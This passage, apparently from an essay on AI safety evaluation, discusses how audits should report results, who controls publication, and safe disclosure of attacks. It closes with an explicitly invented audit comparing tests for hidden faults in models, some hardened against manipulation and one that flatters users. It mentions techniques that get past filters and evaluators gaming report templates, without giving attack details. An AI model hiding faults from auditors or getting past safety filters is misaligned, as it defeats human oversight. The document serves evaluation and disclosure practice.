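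Guidance of this kind has helped only modestly. A Cochrane review by Lucy Turner and colleagues (2012) collected 50 evaluations of the main CONSORT checklist. Journals that endorsed the checklist reported more completely than others on 25 of 27 measures, but only five differences were statistically significant. Journals chose whether to endorse it, so those that did may have reported more completely anyway. Alexander Hodkinson and colleagues (2013) reviewed published assessments of harms reporting against the 2004 recommendations and found that it was still inadequate.

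A compulsory form seems to work better. A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register with fixed tables for harms. Carolina Riveros and colleagues (2013) examined 202 trials with results both on the register and in a journal. Serious harms were fully reported for 99% of the trials on the register and 63% in the journals. Both figures come from the same trials, so differences between careful and careless researchers can't explain the gap, but the sample includes only sponsors who posted their results.

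This suggests that a required table with a row for each kind of loss would improve AI reports more than another list of principles would. AAIMES Network expects evaluators to use more templates but warns that rigid ones could encourage gaming. For example, an auditor could fill in every row but define a loss so narrowly that the count is zero. Even so, readers can challenge a written definition more easily than an omission.

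### Who controls publication

Even a willing evaluator may not be free to publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to one of Reuters' sources, the information a company wants to protect can also be relevant to a model's risks.

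Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't share everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of its training and computing, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to give outsiders deep access and let them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic gives similar reasons for redacting its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it shares in full with its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

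Access and publication rights depend on the evaluator. Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions. METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the categories for redaction are narrow and fixed in advance. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access need its approval to publish. Reuters places the biosecurity organisation SecureBio in that tier, although Anthropic says it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after its current review.

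METR has worked under stricter terms before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the draft. This disclosure is valuable, but it can't show how a veto affects published evidence as a whole. Readers see only the reviews that a developer allowed, so they can't tell from a record of unredacted publications whether it blocked others. Evaluators could solve this by announcing each review when it starts, as medical researchers register trials.

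OpenAI's public guidance also allows for secrecy by asking evaluators to report details of the test "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". It doesn't define those concerns, so a developer could use the exception to remove almost anything. OpenAI does share more with evaluators in private. Since GPT-5, METR and Apollo Research have been able to read its models' intermediate reasoning in their evaluations.

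Critics doubt that these arrangements make evaluators independent. NPR describes a lopsided balance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess. Clubic reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. Unlike the banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

Another objection is that secrecy can hide weak evidence. In AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, notes that Anthropic made claims about a model it was withholding from the public without comparing it to existing automated security tools or giving a false-positive rate. She argues that withholding the model stopped independent experts from checking the claims. Anthropic could have published the comparison and the false-positive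 rate without teaching anyone to attack a computer, even if it had good reason to restrict access to a capable hacking model.

### Time for repairs and safe disclosure

Security researchers have long had to weigh the benefit of warning the public against the risk of helping attackers. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for security holes, normally gives a developer 90 days to repair one before publishing the details. In July 2025, the team began a trial in which it announces which product is affected and when the 90 days end, within about a week of telling the developer. Users then know that a problem exists, but attackers learn little about how to exploit it.

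An AI evaluator could adopt the same two steps, with some changes. A developer may be able to add a filter within days but need months to retrain a model. An attack that works on one company's model may also work on others, so the evaluator might have to notify several developers. If the developer has already released the model's weights, nobody can repair the copies people have downloaded. A fixed deadline is still useful, because without one a developer can delay publication indefinitely by saying repairs are unfinished.

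AAIMES Network recommends giving different levels of detail to the public, the developer, and trusted bodies such as government institutes. Developers may need the full findings, including vulnerabilities, to repair their models. Evaluators can send attack methods securely to trusted bodies but should withhold them from the public. They can publish a description of how they built and checked the test set, perhaps with synthetic examples, instead of the dangerous questions themselves. They should also withhold a large share of each test's questions, because developers could otherwise train on them.

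All eleven items can be reported in aggregate within these limits. An auditor can publish the rule and verdict, the mean and its interval, the distribution of effects, the counts of cases better and worse, and the number of tools that failed, without including any prompts. The largest losses need more care. A statement such as "The test missed one fault that could help someone build a weapon" is usually safe to publish, but the prompt that reveals the fault is not.

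Breaking results down too finely can also help attackers. If a published table showed that nine named techniques almost never get past a filter but another succeeds 90% of the time, attackers would know which one to use. The auditor can combine the results for all ten techniques in the public version and give the breakdown to the developer and a government institute.

Someone outside the company should then confirm that the public version is a fair summary. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted document for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). The published review discusses the redactions and the evidence, so readers can get an outside judgement of the material they can't see.

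### A model report

The report below applies the eleven items to the running example. The auditor ran each test 400 times on each model. The counts are typical of what that many runs would produce, so they differ slightly from the true numbers by chance, which also makes the intervals for the two groups slightly wider than before. The whole example is invented, including the rule, the date, the discarded tools and the details of individual faults.

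| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to replace the standard test with the targeted test in future audits |
| Cases | 100 models with one hidden fault each, of which 40 are hardened. All faults count equally |
| Tests and budget | 400 runs of each test per model, with the same computing limit |
| Rule, fixed on 1 March before the first run | Adopt the targeted test if the interval for the average effect excludes a loss of 3 points or more. Keep the standard test for any named group whose average falls by more than 2 points |
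| Average effect | Detection rose from 43.5% to 45.0%, a gain of 1.5 points (95% interval −2.2 to +5.2) |
| Distribution | Five models gained about 80 points. Effects on the other 95 ranged from −17 to +8 points |
| Better and worse | Detection fell by at least 5 points on 29 models and rose by at least 5 on 11. Repeating the standard test produced 8 falls and 8 rises by chance |
| Named groups | Hardened models: −4.25 points (−8.9 to +0.4). Others: +5.3 points (+0.2 to +10.5) |
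| Largest loss | 17 points, on a hardened model that flatters its users. Fresh runs gave a loss of 10 points |
| Harm outside the test | None found by a live monitor in 40,000 targeted runs without internet access. The true rate could be as high as 1 in 13,000 |
| Tools tried | Three targeted tests, compared on 20 other models. Two found fewer faults than the standard test, so the auditor dropped them |
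| Verdict | Use the targeted test on models that aren't hardened and keep the standard test for those that are |

The auditor could summarise the result for a non-specialist in one sentence: "We estimate that the new test finds about five more faults in every 100 ordinary models but about four fewer in every 100 models trained to resist manipulation, so we will use it only on the ordinary ones."
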